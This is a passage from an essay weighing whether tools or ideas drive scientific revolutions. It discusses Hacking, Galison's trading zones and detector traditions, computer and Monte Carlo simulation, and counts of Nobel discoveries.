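where m is an atom's mass, v its speed, q its charge and B the strength of the magnetic field. At the same speed and charge, neon atoms of mass 22 follow a curve 10 per cent wider than those of mass 20, so the two kinds land in different places. Bachelard observed that atoms do not follow such separate paths in nature. Someone has to produce the paths with equipment, and he called them "reified theorems". If he was right about instruments in general, Dyson's tool-driven revolutions would owe more to earlier ideas than Dyson allowed.

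Hacking did not mention Bachelard in *Representing and Intervening*, but Simons and Vagelli found that he called his and Bachelard's positions "strikingly similar" in another text first published the same year. Hacking's answer to the objection follows from the weak claim. An instrument does depend on theory, but usually not on the theory that its results will affect. When Thomson sorted neon with an early device of this kind around 1912, he relied on the laws of electricity and magnetism. Those laws gave him no reason to expect neon to come in two weights, and the second one surprised him. Franklin reports a related point from the philosopher Robert Ackermann, that an instrument that reads 2 will still read 2 after scientists change their theory, even if they no longer think the reading matters.

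Hacking later weakened this reply with a concession. In 1992 he wrote that laboratory sciences become stable when theories and equipment develop until they fit each other. If so, they agree partly because they were adjusted to fit. The sociologist Andrew Pickering had argued this using Giacomo Morpurgo's search for free quarks, particles that would carry a third or two-thirds of an electron's charge. At first Morpurgo's apparatus gave charges of every size. After he moved two metal plates further apart, it gave only whole multiples of the electron's charge, and he reported that he had found no free quarks. Pickering thought Morpurgo had adjusted his equipment and his theories until they agreed. Franklin replies that physicists had known since Robert Millikan's measurements that almost all charges are whole multiples, so an apparatus that couldn't find those was not working. His reply is convincing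 because the check came from older experiments, not from a theory about quarks. It would not help with a new kind of measurement that had no earlier results to compare with.

Bachelard's work also conflicts with Hacking's account of how philosophers had treated experiment. In his chapter *Experiment* (1983), Hacking wrote that philosophers of science "say almost nothing about experiment". Simons and Vagelli show that this is wrong. Ernst Mach, Pierre Duhem, John Dewey and several others had written about it, and in 1928 Hugo Dingler published a book on experiment in which he too claimed to be a pioneer. French philosophers had also used Bachelard's ideas all along, so Hacking did not rediscover a forgotten topic.

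The complaint was more justified for the English-language work Hacking knew best. Franklin points out that Kuhn's 1978 history of the origins of quantum theory hardly mentions the measurements of radiation from hot bodies that led Max Planck to the idea of the quantum. The strong claim is false whether or not Hacking was the first to attack it.

### Styles of reasoning and the probabilistic revolution

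Hacking also considered changes much larger than a single experiment or theory, asking in 1987 whether there had been a probabilistic revolution between 1800 and 1930. Around 1800 Pierre-Simon Laplace held that chance only reflects our ignorance of causes. By 1930 most physicists thought that some events in atoms really happen by chance, and governments, insurers and biologists reasoned with statistics. Yet no single theory had collapsed, and there was no crisis of the kind Kuhn described.

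In Hacking's view, the change was in the *style of reasoning*. Martínez (2025), in *Leviathan and the Air Pump*, describes a style as a general method of inquiry that many sciences can share, with its own objects, kinds of evidence and standards of proof. Hacking's list of styles, adapted from the historian Alistair Crombie, includes mathematical proof, measurement, building models by analogy, classification, statistics and tracing how things developed over time. Hacking added a laboratory style, in which people build apparatus to create new phenomena, and took Robert Boyle's seventeenth-century air pump as its starting point.

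A style also makes new statements possible. "The suicide rate in Paris is steady" is neither true nor false until someone has a way to count suicides and compare the numbers with the population. In the early nineteenth century, governments began to publish many such counts. The astronomer Adolphe Quetelet noticed that many rates barely changed from year to year. He also showed that the chest sizes of Scottish soldiers followed the bell-shaped curve astronomers used for measurement errors. In 1860 Maxwell used the same curve for the speeds of molecules in a gas.

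This revolution is hard to classify as either tool-driven or idea-driven. Hacking dates the emergence of probability to about 1660, long before it changed most sciences. The published counts came much later and were tools in the sense used here. Martínez notes how much work a census takes, from hiring people and inventing codes to catching those who make up their numbers. But people looking at the counts also had a new idea, that a population might obey laws of its own.

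### The marks of an emplacement revolution

Schweber and Wächter built on Hacking's essay in 2000 and applied it to computer modelling of complex systems. In 2011 the philosopher Paul Humphreys contrasted *emplacement* revolutions, which add a new way of doing science alongside the old ones, with replacement revolutions. Schweber combined Hacking's and Humphreys's notions. In his account, such a revolution involves several disciplines, founds or rebuilds institutions, comes with large social changes and introduces a new style of reasoning. It also mixes pure and applied work, usually takes a long time and leaves "a different feel to the world".

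Computer simulation is a good test because it began recently enough for the evidence to be plentiful.

| Mark | Probability, 1800–1930 | Computer simulation since 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Several disciplines | Physics, biology, medicine, social science | Physics, climate science, biology, economics and many others |
| New institutions | Government statistical offices and statistical societies | Supercomputer centres and joint forecasting centres |
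| Social change | Insurance, public health and social policy that rely on rates | Better weather forecasts and climate policy, though computers changed society in many other ways too |
| New style of reasoning | Laws about populations instead of individuals | Disputed |
| Older methods continue | Yes | Mostly |

Schweber's main example is quantum physics from 1900 to 1980. He thinks its new style was to describe matter in levels, such as atoms, nuclei and the particles inside them, where discoveries at one level leave the theories of higher levels largely intact. But quantum mechanics also contradicted the older account of how electrons move in atoms, and physicists gave that account up. Dyson and Kuhn treated quantum mechanics as a replacement, and it looks like one over a few years in the 1920s, but more like an emplacement over the full eighty years. Schweber allows for this by saying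 that an emplacement revolution need not abandon *all* earlier concepts, but this criterion is too generous because hardly any revolution abandons all of them.

### Whether computer simulation qualifies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* defines a simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that works out step by step approximately how a mathematical model behaves. The program calculates each state of a system from the one before. Researchers in meteorology and nuclear physics developed the method just after the Second World War, and it later spread to other fields. Chaos theory developed alongside it. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simulated weather pattern from a printout that rounded one number from 0.506127 to 0.506, and the new weather soon looked nothing like the old. Henri Poincaré had understood decades earlier that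 tiny differences can have such effects, but the subject became an active field only when researchers had computers.

Simulation clearly has most of the marks of a revolution that replaces nothing. Physicists kept doing experiments and working out theories on paper, and Schweber says we should now speak of computational physics alongside experimental and theoretical physics. There are exceptions, such as nuclear weapons research. Since the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, its weapons scientists have relied on simulations and smaller experiments instead of full explosions. But the tests ended for political reasons, not because anyone had shown that explosions were a bad source of evidence.

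It is hard to say whether simulation is a new style of reasoning, but this question matters most because Schweber defines these revolutions by their style. Building models by analogy was already on Hacking's list, and people can simulate things without a computer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, American army engineers in the 1950s built a working scale model of San Francisco Bay, filled with real water, to study proposed changes to the bay. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation needs only a chessboard and two kinds of pieces. Each piece moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind, and even a mild preference for similar neighbours can lead to complete segregation. These examples suggest that computers only speed up an old style of reasoning.

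The way researchers decide which simulations to believe makes a better case for a new style. A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes too large to show individual clouds, so modellers add a rule of thumb that links average cloudiness to average humidity. Basic physics does not supply that rule, so modellers have to judge the results in other ways, such as comparing them with past weather or running many versions and seeing how far they agree. A statement that warming will *probably* fall within some range can depend on such runs, and nobody could have supported it that way before computers. This resembles Hacking's argument about microscopes and has the same weakness. If several models use the same rule for clouds, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Simulation has changed what scientists accept as evidence, but whether that is a new style or a new use of modelling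 and statistics depends on how finely one divides styles, and Hacking gives no rule for that.

### What would count against an emplacement

The idea of a revolution that replaces nothing is useful only if some revolutions do replace something. One sign of replacement is that people can't accept the new work without rejecting the old. Chemists, for example, could not accept Lavoisier's account of burning and keep phlogiston. A historian can also check whether textbooks still teach the older method and whether people who use it still get jobs and publish.

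A change can also be too small to count as a revolution. Electronic calculators replaced slide rules in many sciences within a few years, but engineers used them to answer the questions they already had and judged the answers by the same standards. Simulation would look like the same kind of change if it only ever settled questions that people could have asked and answered before, given more time. Lorenz's work is hard to describe that way, because he wasn't looking for chaos when he found it.

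Social change is the least reliable of the marks. Computers transformed banking and telephones as well as physics, so a historian who credits simulation with changing society has to point to a change that would not have happened without it, such as modern weather forecasting. A "different feel to the world" is too vague to test and would be better left off the list.

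## Galison on theory, experiment and instruments as separate traditions

Hacking showed that experimenters can do good work without a theory to test. Peter Galison, a Harvard historian of science who also trained in physics, added that the people who build instruments have a history of their own. His book *Image and Logic* (1997) is about the detectors physicists used to study subatomic particles. Dyson named tool-driven science "Galisonian" after him, but Galison denies that tools generally drive science.

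### Three diagrams of the history of science

In *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor*, Galison (1988) compares three ways of dividing the history of science into periods. He draws each as a diagram in which time runs left to right, each row stands for one kind of work, and a gap in a row marks a break with what came before.

The logical positivists, a group of philosophers active in Vienna in the 1920s, wanted to build all of science on simple reports of experience. Rudolf Carnap gave the example of a report that records a pointer at 5, a spark, an explosion and a smell of ozone. On this view, such reports accumulate while theories come and go, so the positivist diagram shows observation as one long bar at the bottom and successive theories as a row of shorter bars above it. For example, chemists gave up phlogiston because oxygen organised the same laboratory results better.

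In the antipositivist diagram, theory is the bottom row, observation is the top row, and both break at the same points. In the 1950s and 1960s, Kuhn, Paul Feyerabend and others based this view on theory-ladenness, the idea that observations presuppose theory. If they do, a change of theory also changes the observations, and nothing continues unbroken from one period to the next.

The two camps disagreed even about small episodes. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the wavelengths of visible light that hydrogen gives off:

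wavelength = 364.5 nanometres × n² / (n² − 4)

Balmer's formula gives 656 nanometres, hydrogen's red line, when n = 3, and 486 nanometres, a blue-green line, when n = 4. Anders Ångström had already measured the lines, and in 1913 Niels Bohr explained the formula with his model of the atom. The philosopher Carl Hempel saw this as a model case of science moving from measurements to a formula and then to a theory. Imre Lakatos, an antipositivist, thought physics would hardly have been delayed without Balmer, because theorists would have derived his results anyway. That is hard to believe, since Bohr later recalled that everything became clear to him when he saw Balmer's formula.

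Galison's diagram has three rows, for instruments, theory and experiment. The breaks fall at different places in each row, like the joints in a brick wall, an arrangement he calls *intercalation*. When quantum mechanics transformed theory in 1926 and 1927, experimenters went on measuring spectra and heat capacities much as before. Instruments can also change while theory stays the same. In Harvard Magazine's *A Discipline Dissected*, the physicist James Trefil points out that no particular change in theory accompanied the switch from cloud chambers to bubble chambers after the Second World War.

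Galison, in *Trading Zone*, gives a reason for breaks in theory, experiment and instruments to be staggered. He expects experimenters to test a radically new theory with the instruments they trust most, because if the instrument were new as well, they couldn't tell whether a strange result came from nature or from the equipment. Each group makes this choice for itself, so the staggering, which keeps the whole field stable, can arise without anyone planning it.

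The diagram makes fewer predictions than the two it replaces. Galison allows that breaks in different rows sometimes coincide, and leaves historians to find out when. He also based the three rows on twentieth-century physics, where theorists, experimenters and instrument builders have separate journals and conferences. Enrico Fermi was a hero to physicists partly because he did important work in both theory and experiment, as hardly anyone else did. In microbiology the same people usually do both. In *Author's Response*, Galison (1999) accepts that intercalation is useful only where the kinds of work are at least partly independent. But one good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that theory and experiment *must* break together, and the experiments of 1926 and 1927 provide one.

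Galison also disagrees with Hacking about theory. Hacking believed electrons were real because experimenters can use them to change other things, and he doubted objects that only theory required, such as black holes. Galison replies that theorists are not free to say anything they like. A theorist who splits one term of an equation in two may find that electric charge is no longer conserved, and one who leaves out a particle may get probabilities that make no sense. Black holes kept appearing in the calculations even when theorists made very different assumptions about matter. Astronomers have since detected black holes colliding, although nobody can manipulate one, so Galison was right that theory can give good reasons for belief.

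### Pictures and counts

*Image and Logic* follows instruments from one experiment to another. Galison (1999), in *What can particle physicists count on?*, sorts the instruments into two traditions. In each, teachers passed techniques and standards of proof on to their students. Physicists in the *image* tradition wanted pictures of particles so clear that a single picture could settle a question. Physicists in the *logic* tradition counted large numbers of particles and argued from the statistics.

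| Detector | Tradition | What a passing particle leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud chamber | Image | A trail of droplets in damp air |
| Nuclear emulsion | Image | A line of dark grains in a thick photographic coating |
| Bubble chamber | Image | A trail of bubbles in a liquid that is about to boil |
| Geiger–Müller counter | Logic | A pulse of current |
| Spark chamber | Logic | Sparks between charged plates |
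| Wire chamber | Logic | Pulses on the nearest wires |

The cloud chamber came from the study of weather, not from a theory of subatomic particles. In the 1890s the Scottish physicist Charles Wilson wanted to make clouds in the laboratory. He cooled damp air by letting it expand suddenly, and found that droplets formed on ions, or electrically charged atoms. A fast charged particle leaves a trail of ions, so the droplets show its path. According to Galison, Wilson was looking for the simplest raindrop and the individual carrier of charge in the same experiments, although the Royal Society's archive now files his notebooks separately under meteorology and physics.

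Carl Anderson's discovery of the positron in 1932 shows that a single picture could be evidence for a new particle. He photographed a track that crossed a lead plate in a magnetic field and curved more sharply on one side of the plate. Particles lose speed in lead, and slower ones curve more, so Anderson knew which way the particle had gone. From that and the direction of the curve, he worked out that its charge was positive. A proton, the only positive particle he could compare it with, would have stopped after about 5 millimetres on such a curve. This track was more than 5 centimetres long, so the particle had to be much lighter than a proton.

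A counter can't show any of this, because it records only that something went through. In 1929 Walther Bothe and Werner Kolhörster put one counter above another and recorded the pulses that came from both at once, each probably caused by a single particle crossing both. Then they put about 4 centimetres of gold between the counters. Roughly three-quarters of the double pulses remained, so most of these particles, which came from the sky, could pass through a thick block of metal. They had learned something about a whole population of particles without seeing the path of any one.

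Each method has a weakness that the other lacks. A single picture may show a freak event, or a familiar particle that looks like something new because it happened to hit an atom. Counting many events guards against such flukes. If known processes produce 100 counts on average, chance typically shifts the total by about 10, the square root of 100, so 105 counts would be weak evidence of something new and 150 would be strong evidence. But physicists have to decide in advance which combinations of pulses to record, so they may miss something they didn't expect.

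The traditions also differed in how people worked. Luis Alvarez built large bubble chambers at Berkeley with a group that Harvard Magazine puts at 30 to 60 people. Engineers who had handled liquid hydrogen for bomb tests helped to build them, and teams of scanners, usually women, examined the photographs. Galison explains that Alvarez gave machines the repetitive work and relied on people to notice strange events, which he thought people would always do better. Many physicists in the logic tradition disliked this factory-style work and wanted to build, run and analyse their experiments themselves. Physicists therefore chose a detector partly for the kind of work they wanted to do, which is left out if we say that tools simply cause discoveries.

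The traditions merged in the last quarter of the century, when electronic detectors could make pictures out of counts. In a time projection chamber, a particle knocks electrons off atoms of gas, and an electric field pulls the electrons to sensors at one end. Each sensor's position gives two coordinates, and the arrival time gives the third:

distance from the sensors = drift speed × drift time

Electrons that drift at 5 centimetres per microsecond and arrive after 20 microseconds started 100 centimetres away. A computer can use such measurements to reconstruct the three-dimensional tracks of millions of particles, so physicists no longer had to choose between a good picture and a large sample. Physicists in the logic tradition could also use the track-analysis programs that the bubble chamber groups had written, which helped with the merger.

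### How the groups work together

Theorists, experimenters and instrument builders belong to different communities and often disagree about what exists and what counts as proof. If they are as separate as Galison claims, it is hard to see how one group's work could support another's. He compares the three traditions to layers of rotting plywood that separate from each other. Kuhn used the same signs to identify paradigms that cannot be strictly compared. Galison therefore seemed to have made Kuhn's problem worse, because people who couldn't understand each other would now be working in the same building.

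His answer is the *trading zone*, a place or practice in which groups coordinate their work locally without agreeing on what it means. He borrowed the idea from anthropology. In Colombia's Cauca Valley, some peasants believed that they could secretly baptise a banknote, which would then return to its owner and bring other notes with it. The landowners saw money as neutral, but the two groups could still agree on the price of eggs.

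Measurements of fast electrons in the early 1900s are a closer test, because Kuhn had used the concept of mass as an example of incommensurability. Max Abraham thought that an electron was a rigid sphere whose mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field. Hendrik Lorentz thought that it also flattened as it moved through the ether. Einstein's theory needed neither the ether nor any account of what electrons consist of. All three predicted that a fast electron would be harder to push sideways than a slow one, and Lorentz's and Einstein's theories gave the same formula:

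mass in motion = mass at rest ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the electron's speed and c is the speed of light. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, this formula gives a mass 2.3 times as large as at rest, while Abraham's more complicated formula gives 1.8 times. Walter Kaufmann bent the paths of fast electrons with electric and magnetic fields, and his results favoured Abraham. Lorentz wrote that he would have to abandon his hypothesis. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the experiment correctly, but he analysed the data in detail and never called the experiment irrelevant to his theory. Alfred Bucherer's measurements in 1908 then favoured the formula that Lorentz and Einstein shared.

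Kuhn had written that Newton's and Einstein's kinds of mass can be measured in the same way only at low speeds. But the physicists in Galison's example compared rival kinds of mass at very high speeds, and they all understood what was at stake. The example therefore counters the strict version of incommensurability. It also shows that people in a trading zone need to agree on very little, since no measurement of this kind could decide between Lorentz and Einstein, who still disagreed about the ether, space and time.

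Groups that trade for long enough often develop a simplified shared language, which linguists call a *pidgin*. If children grow up speaking it and it becomes a full language, it is a *creole*. Galison thinks something similar happened at the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, where physicists and engineers developed radar during the Second World War. Engineers normally treated a circuit as a set of simple parts, but this method failed for microwaves because they are about as long as the parts. The physicists could start from Maxwell's equations, but the calculations were too long to be practical. Julian Schwinger and his colleagues worked out imaginary circuits that behaved like the real equipment in the ways that mattered, and engineers could use these with their ordinary algebra. Seminars at the laboratory grew into courses, and the pidgin had become a creole by the electronics boom after the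 war, when students could learn the subject without first training in either field theory or radio engineering.

The exchange also changed theory. Schwinger later said he had learned from his work on radar to set aside the details that an experiment doesn't probe. After the war he used the same approach to deal with the infinities that had blocked calculations about electrons and light. Engineers had given a theorist a way of thinking, which is hard to classify as either a tool-driven or an idea-driven change.

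A pidgin deliberately leaves things out. In the 1960s James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote two volumes on the quantum theory of particles, the first of them for experimenters as well as students. It gives rules for calculating how particles scatter, but most of the proofs are in the second. The main symbol, ψ, describes a single particle in the first volume, but in the second it stands for something that can create and destroy particles at every point in space. Yet an experimenter and a theorist can use the two volumes to calculate how light scatters from an electron and expect the same answer.

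The comparison with language describes cooperation better than it explains it. Galison admits that nobody knows what mental processes allow people to build a trading zone. The idea also requires groups to trade enough to support each other but not so much that they stop being separate, and historians can judge that balance only case by case.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random numbers to calculate how a physical process is likely to turn out, shows how a trading zone can grow into a profession. Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann developed the method soon after the Second World War to study how neutrons spread through a nuclear weapon. The equations were too hard to solve directly, so a computer followed imaginary neutrons one at a time. To find how far a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus, the program picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates

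distance = −(average distance between collisions) × ln u

If the average distance is 5 centimetres and the random number u is 0.5, the neutron travels 3.5 centimetres. Another random number then decides whether the nucleus deflects the neutron, absorbs it, or splits and releases more neutrons. The program follows every new neutron in the same way, then starts again with another initial neutron. If 2,000 of 10,000 neutrons escape, the estimated chance of escape is 20 per cent, with a typical error of 0.4 percentage points. Simulating four times as many neutrons would halve the error.

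Galison reports that people who used the Monte Carlo method disagreed about what it was. Some thought it belonged to experiment, because no two runs came out the same. Others thought it represented nature better than equations did, because nature is random too. Mathematicians and weapon designers could leave this question open as long as they agreed on how to draw the random numbers and count the neutrons.

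Particle physicists now use the method to connect theory with detectors. Suppose a theory predicts that a certain particle will decay 1,000 times during an experiment. Engineers describe the detector's shape and materials, and a program uses that description to simulate each decay and calculate that the detector should record about 300. If the experimenters record 290, the result is consistent with the theory, because chance alone typically shifts the total by about 17. If they record 500, either the theory or the description of the detector is wrong. Neither the theorist nor the engineer needs to understand the other's work.

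Eventually some physicists specialised in simulation. Galison describes a graduate student who earns a doctorate by simulating part of a detector that may never be built. She is partly a theorist and partly an experimenter, and Galison says elsewhere that neither group fully accepted the people who did such work. The previous sections counted software as a tool, so a Monte Carlo program is one. But its users still had to work out together when a simulated result counts as evidence.

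The historian David Gooding, who reviewed the book in the same symposium as Galison's outline, doubts that Monte Carlo simulation was so new. Scientists had long used thought experiments, in which they imagine a physical process and reason about what must happen. Galison agrees that the two have something in common, but replies that a thought experiment comes out the same every time, while a Monte Carlo run does not. This reply is weak, because a program started from the same settings produces the same "random" numbers and repeats the run exactly. A better reply is that nobody can work out the result of ten thousand random paths in their head. Galison's evidence about people is stronger still, since thought experiments never produced a separate profession.

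### Whether Dyson was right to enlist Galison

Dyson only sometimes presented Galison as a champion of tools. In a passage that Quotewise attributes to him and that *Kuhn and Galison* (2019) gives at greater length, he says the two men differ mostly in emphasis. He says Kuhn saw science as a theoretical physicist does and took the data for granted, while Galison sees it as an experimental physicist does and describes the ingenuity and organisation that produce new data. But Dyson (2012) used "Galisonian" for cases in which the tools came first, such as the telegraph and telephone, which preceded information theory. Jogalekar then wrote in Scientific American of "Galisonian revolutions", meaning revolutions that come mainly from experimental tools.

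Galison had rejected this view before Dyson named it after him. In 1988 Galison wrote that he did not want to replace the older accounts with "technological determinism", the view that technology determines how everything else develops. Describing his diagram in *Trading Zone*, he says that "no one level is privileged". In 1999 he added that a history divided by experiments would be no better than one divided by theories, and that he did not consider instruments a more fundamental source of knowledge than theory.

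Galison's view also undermines Dyson's question of whether a tool or an idea started a revolution. Dyson assumes that a revolution is a single event, but in Galison's diagram there may be no such event, because instruments, theory and experiment break with the past in different decades. A historian who puts the whole episode under "tools" or "ideas" has to ignore two of the diagram's three rows.

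Still, Dyson's reading has more support than these denials suggest. *Image and Logic* starts with instruments and follows them across many experiments. The philosopher William McKinney concluded from it that Galison sees science as technological in essence. Galison agreed, but added that tools carry human values and that instruments don't rank above theory. He also called the cloud chamber a condition for a new kind of argument about whether particles are real. His later work, which he discusses in *Einstein's Time*, connected even Einstein's theory of relativity with the technology for coordinating clocks. Jogalekar points to the many diagrams of instruments and circuits in *Image and Logic*, but these are weak evidence because any book about detectors would have them.

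The bubble chamber makes a better case for Dyson. During the 1950s and 1960s, Alvarez's group and others found dozens of short-lived particles that nobody could explain. In 1964 Murray Gell-Mann and George Zweig independently proposed that many of the known particles consist of smaller ones, which Gell-Mann called quarks. This change in theory came about ten years after the change in instruments, as intercalation allows. But it also fits Dyson's definition of a tool-driven revolution, because the instrument had revealed new things that needed explaining. So a break in one tradition may help cause a break in another even when the two happen years apart.

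Physicists also used bubble chambers to look for particles that theory predicted. In 1962 Gell-Mann noticed a gap in a pattern of known particles and predicted that a new one, the omega-minus, would fill it. Physicists at Brookhaven searched about 100,000 bubble chamber photographs and found it in a single picture in 1964. Supporters of Kuhn can cite this discovery, just as supporters of Dyson can cite the particles that surprised everyone.

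Dyson could also reply that his claim is compatible with Galison's, since Galison denies that tools must lead, while Dyson says only that they have led more often. But Galison's work can't confirm Dyson's tally, because Galison chose to study instruments in one science during one century. In his own examples, sometimes experiment led and sometimes theory did. Experimenters went ahead with almost no help from theory in the first years of high-temperature superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures theorists had thought impossible. In the 1980s theorists studied strings, tiny vibrating objects that might make up all particles, with no clear prospect of testing the idea.

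## What "driven" can mean, and what counts of discoveries show

The claim that tools drive scientific revolutions can mean at least four things. It can mean that a revolution would have been impossible without a certain tool (*necessity*), or that the tool was the last ingredient to arrive (*timing*). It can mean that the tool revealed facts that theorists then had to explain, which is how Dyson defined a tool-driven revolution (*effect*). Or it can mean that most revolutions are tool-driven in one of these senses (*frequency*). Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

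Superconductivity is an example. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found that mercury loses all its electrical resistance at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. He needed liquid helium to get that cold, and his laboratory in Leiden was the only one that could make it. So the tool was necessary for the discovery, but nobody could explain the result until John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer did 46 years later. If the breakthrough is understanding superconductivity rather than discovering it, the last thing it needed was an idea.

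### A rule for timing

The timing claim is the easiest to state exactly:

date of breakthrough = the later of (date of the idea, date of the tool) + lag

The lag is the time people take to put the idea and the tool together, gather data and convince their colleagues. Suppose the idea dates from 1900, the tool from 1950, and the lag is five years, so the breakthrough comes in 1955. Having the idea ten years sooner would not have changed that date, but having the tool ten years sooner would have moved the breakthrough to 1945, so the tool was the limiting factor. The rule uses only dates, so it applies to neural networks as well as telescopes.

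Gravitational waves seem to be a perfect case. Einstein predicted in 1916 that accelerating masses send out ripples that slightly stretch and squeeze space. Physicists describe the strength of a wave by the fraction by which it changes a length:

h = change in length ÷ length

On 14 September 2015 the two LIGO detectors in the United States recorded a wave from a pair of merging black holes, with a peak strain h of about 10⁻²¹. Each detector compares the lengths of two 4-kilometre arms, so the difference in length was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly a four-hundredth of the width of a proton. Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, uses LIGO as an example of how a new instrument leads to a discovery, and notes that it can measure changes as small as a ten-thousandth of a proton's width. Nobody could have built anything like it in 1916. An earlier version of LIGO searched from 2002 to 2010 without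 finding anything, but the improved version found a wave almost as soon as it was running. Physicists had waited 99 years for the tool, and the lag between the tool and the discovery was close to zero.

The date of the idea depends on what counts as the idea, though. In 1936 Einstein thought he had proved that gravitational waves do not exist, until a colleague pointed out an error. Physicists were still arguing in the 1950s about whether the waves carry energy. Rainer Weiss did not work out in detail how to detect them with lasers, and which kinds of noise would hide them, until 1972. If the idea was a workable plan for a detector, the wait was 43 years instead of 99, but the tool still came last, so the verdict is the same.

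Special relativity, in contrast, was idea-driven by the timing rule. Einstein published it in 1905, and every instrument he needed had existed for years. Maxwell's equations dated from the 1860s. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had compared the speed of light in two directions and found no sign that the earth moves through an ether.

Galison's *Einstein's Clocks, Poincaré's Maps* (2003) makes this verdict harder to accept. Railways and mapmakers needed clocks in different places to agree, and engineers coordinated them with electrical signals. Einstein worked at the patent office in Bern, where inventors were applying for patents on such systems. His 1905 paper defines what it means for two distant clocks to agree in a similar way. Someone at clock A sends a flash of light to clock B at time t₁, and the reflection returns at time t₂. The clocks agree if B showed

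(t₁ + t₂) ÷ 2

when the flash arrived. If the flash leaves at 0 and returns after 2 microseconds, for example, B should have shown 1 microsecond. Observers who move relative to each other and both use this rule will disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, and most of the theory's strange results follow from that. Poincaré, who worked for the French office responsible for longitude, had described a similar exchange of signals in 1900.

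If clock networks helped Einstein think of this definition, the date of the idea depended partly on the date of the tool, and the rule wrongly treats the two as independent. How much they helped is uncertain. Einstein later credited his reading of the philosophers David Hume and Ernst Mach, and Galison does not claim that the clocks caused the theory. Surveyors had also been comparing clocks by telegraph for half a century, so the technology can't explain why relativity arrived in 1905 rather than 1885. At most, it can explain why Einstein and Poincaré both approached the problem through clocks and signals.

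### When the observation comes first

The timing rule has a worse problem with surprise discoveries. Physicists had used electrical discharge tubes for decades before Röntgen noticed X-rays in 1895, and they did not settle what X-rays are until 1912. Because the explanation came last, the idea was the limiting factor under the timing rule, but the discovery was tool-driven under Dyson's definition. The two tend to disagree whenever an observation comes before its explanation.

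| Episode | Was a particular tool necessary? | What came last? | Did the tool reveal facts that needed explaining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1895 | Yes, a discharge tube | The explanation | Yes |
| Superconductivity, 1911 | Yes, equipment for making liquid helium | The explanation | Yes |
| Special relativity, 1905 | Doubtful | The idea | No, the puzzling facts were already known |
| Gravitational waves, 2015 | Yes, a detector like LIGO | The tool | Mostly no, though the black holes were unexpectedly heavy |

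Schindler (2025), in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, gives figures for both orders of events. He identified 71 separate achievements in the official citations for the physics Nobel Prizes from 1972 to 2024. He classed 27 as instruments, 10 as general theory and one as modelling. The other 33 were discoveries of a new kind of thing or a new property. For each of these 33, he recorded when someone first observed it and when someone first understood, at least roughly, what it was.

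In 19 of the 33 cases the observation came first, and the median wait for the right concept was one year. In the other 14, which include gravitational waves, theorists predicted the thing first, and the median wait for the observation was 38 years. Counting only which came last overstates how often ideas were the limit, because a one-year wait hardly counts as a limit, while 38 years is most of a career.

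The averages are less lopsided than the medians because a few explanations took a very long time. The average wait was 13.1 years for a concept and 26.9 years for an observation. Over all 33 discoveries, physicists waited about 250 years for concepts and about 380 years for observations, so observations account for about 60 per cent of the total. This is the best evidence for the timing claim, though it covers only one science and half a century.

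How Nobel committees choose discoveries affects these figures. Schindler found only one prize that came before anyone had a correct explanation, the 1987 award for high-temperature superconductors. Surprises that still lack an explanation are therefore almost entirely missing, and including them would lengthen the typical wait for an explanation. Unconfirmed predictions are missing too. For example, theorists proposed in 1974 that protons decay, and physicists have searched for this decay with large detectors ever since without success. Schindler also suggests that committees may favour predictions that were especially hard to confirm.

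An observation can also be delayed when the tool for it already exists. In 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted the cosmic microwave background and put its temperature at about 5 degrees above absolute zero. The physicist Steven Weinberg later argued that radio astronomers could have detected it well before Penzias and Wilson did. If he was right, the idea and the tool were both available for years, and the detection came late because few people took the idea seriously and most of those who could have made the measurement didn't know about the prediction.

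Schindler also found that the Nobel Foundation's documents described all 19 discoveries that started with an observation as surprising, but only one of the 14 predicted discoveries. This fits Dyson's view that instruments reveal things nobody had thought of. But the documents also described half of the predicted discoveries as revolutionary, compared with 74 per cent of those that started with an observation. So Dyson's definition leaves out observations that physicists considered revolutionary even though they had expected them.

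### Whether every discovery needs a new tool

In *Redefining the scientific method*, Krauss (2024) makes the strongest case that tools are necessary for discovery. He studied 761 major discoveries, comprising all 533 that won a science Nobel from 1901 to 2022 and 228 others from textbooks that list great scientists. For each, he recorded the methods and instruments in the paper that announced it. He first counted how many discoveries followed the usual method of observing, experimenting and testing a hypothesis. Since 1900, a quarter left out at least one of the three. Six per cent involved no observation, 23 per cent no experiment, and 17 per cent no test of a hypothesis. But every discovery used what he calls sophisticated methods or instruments, so he concludes that these are necessary for discovery.

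Krauss (2025) reached a similar conclusion about whole areas of research in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*. He traces more than 350 fields to a method or tool without which, he argues, they would have been impossible. New statistical techniques, X-ray devices, microscopes and spectrometers each led to more than ten fields. He also writes that how fast new fields appear depends mainly on how fast scientists create tools.

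These results depend heavily on what counts as a method. Krauss includes statistics, computation and even algebra and calculus, and *Redefining the scientific method* reports that 62 per cent of the discoveries used statistical methods. By this standard even Einstein's general theory of relativity needed a tool, since he wrote it in a kind of calculus that Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had developed by 1900. Krauss excludes hypotheses and theoretical frameworks, so the definition isn't empty. But it is hard to think of a prize-winning discovery in modern physics or chemistry that used no mathematics, statistics or advanced instruments, so it means little that all the discoveries met the definition.

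Some of the fields count as tool-driven by definition. Krauss says that about a quarter of all the fields, or nearly 90, consist of the method or tool itself, such as laser physics and X-ray crystallography. Nobody could have studied laser physics without lasers, but this doesn't explain what made lasers possible.

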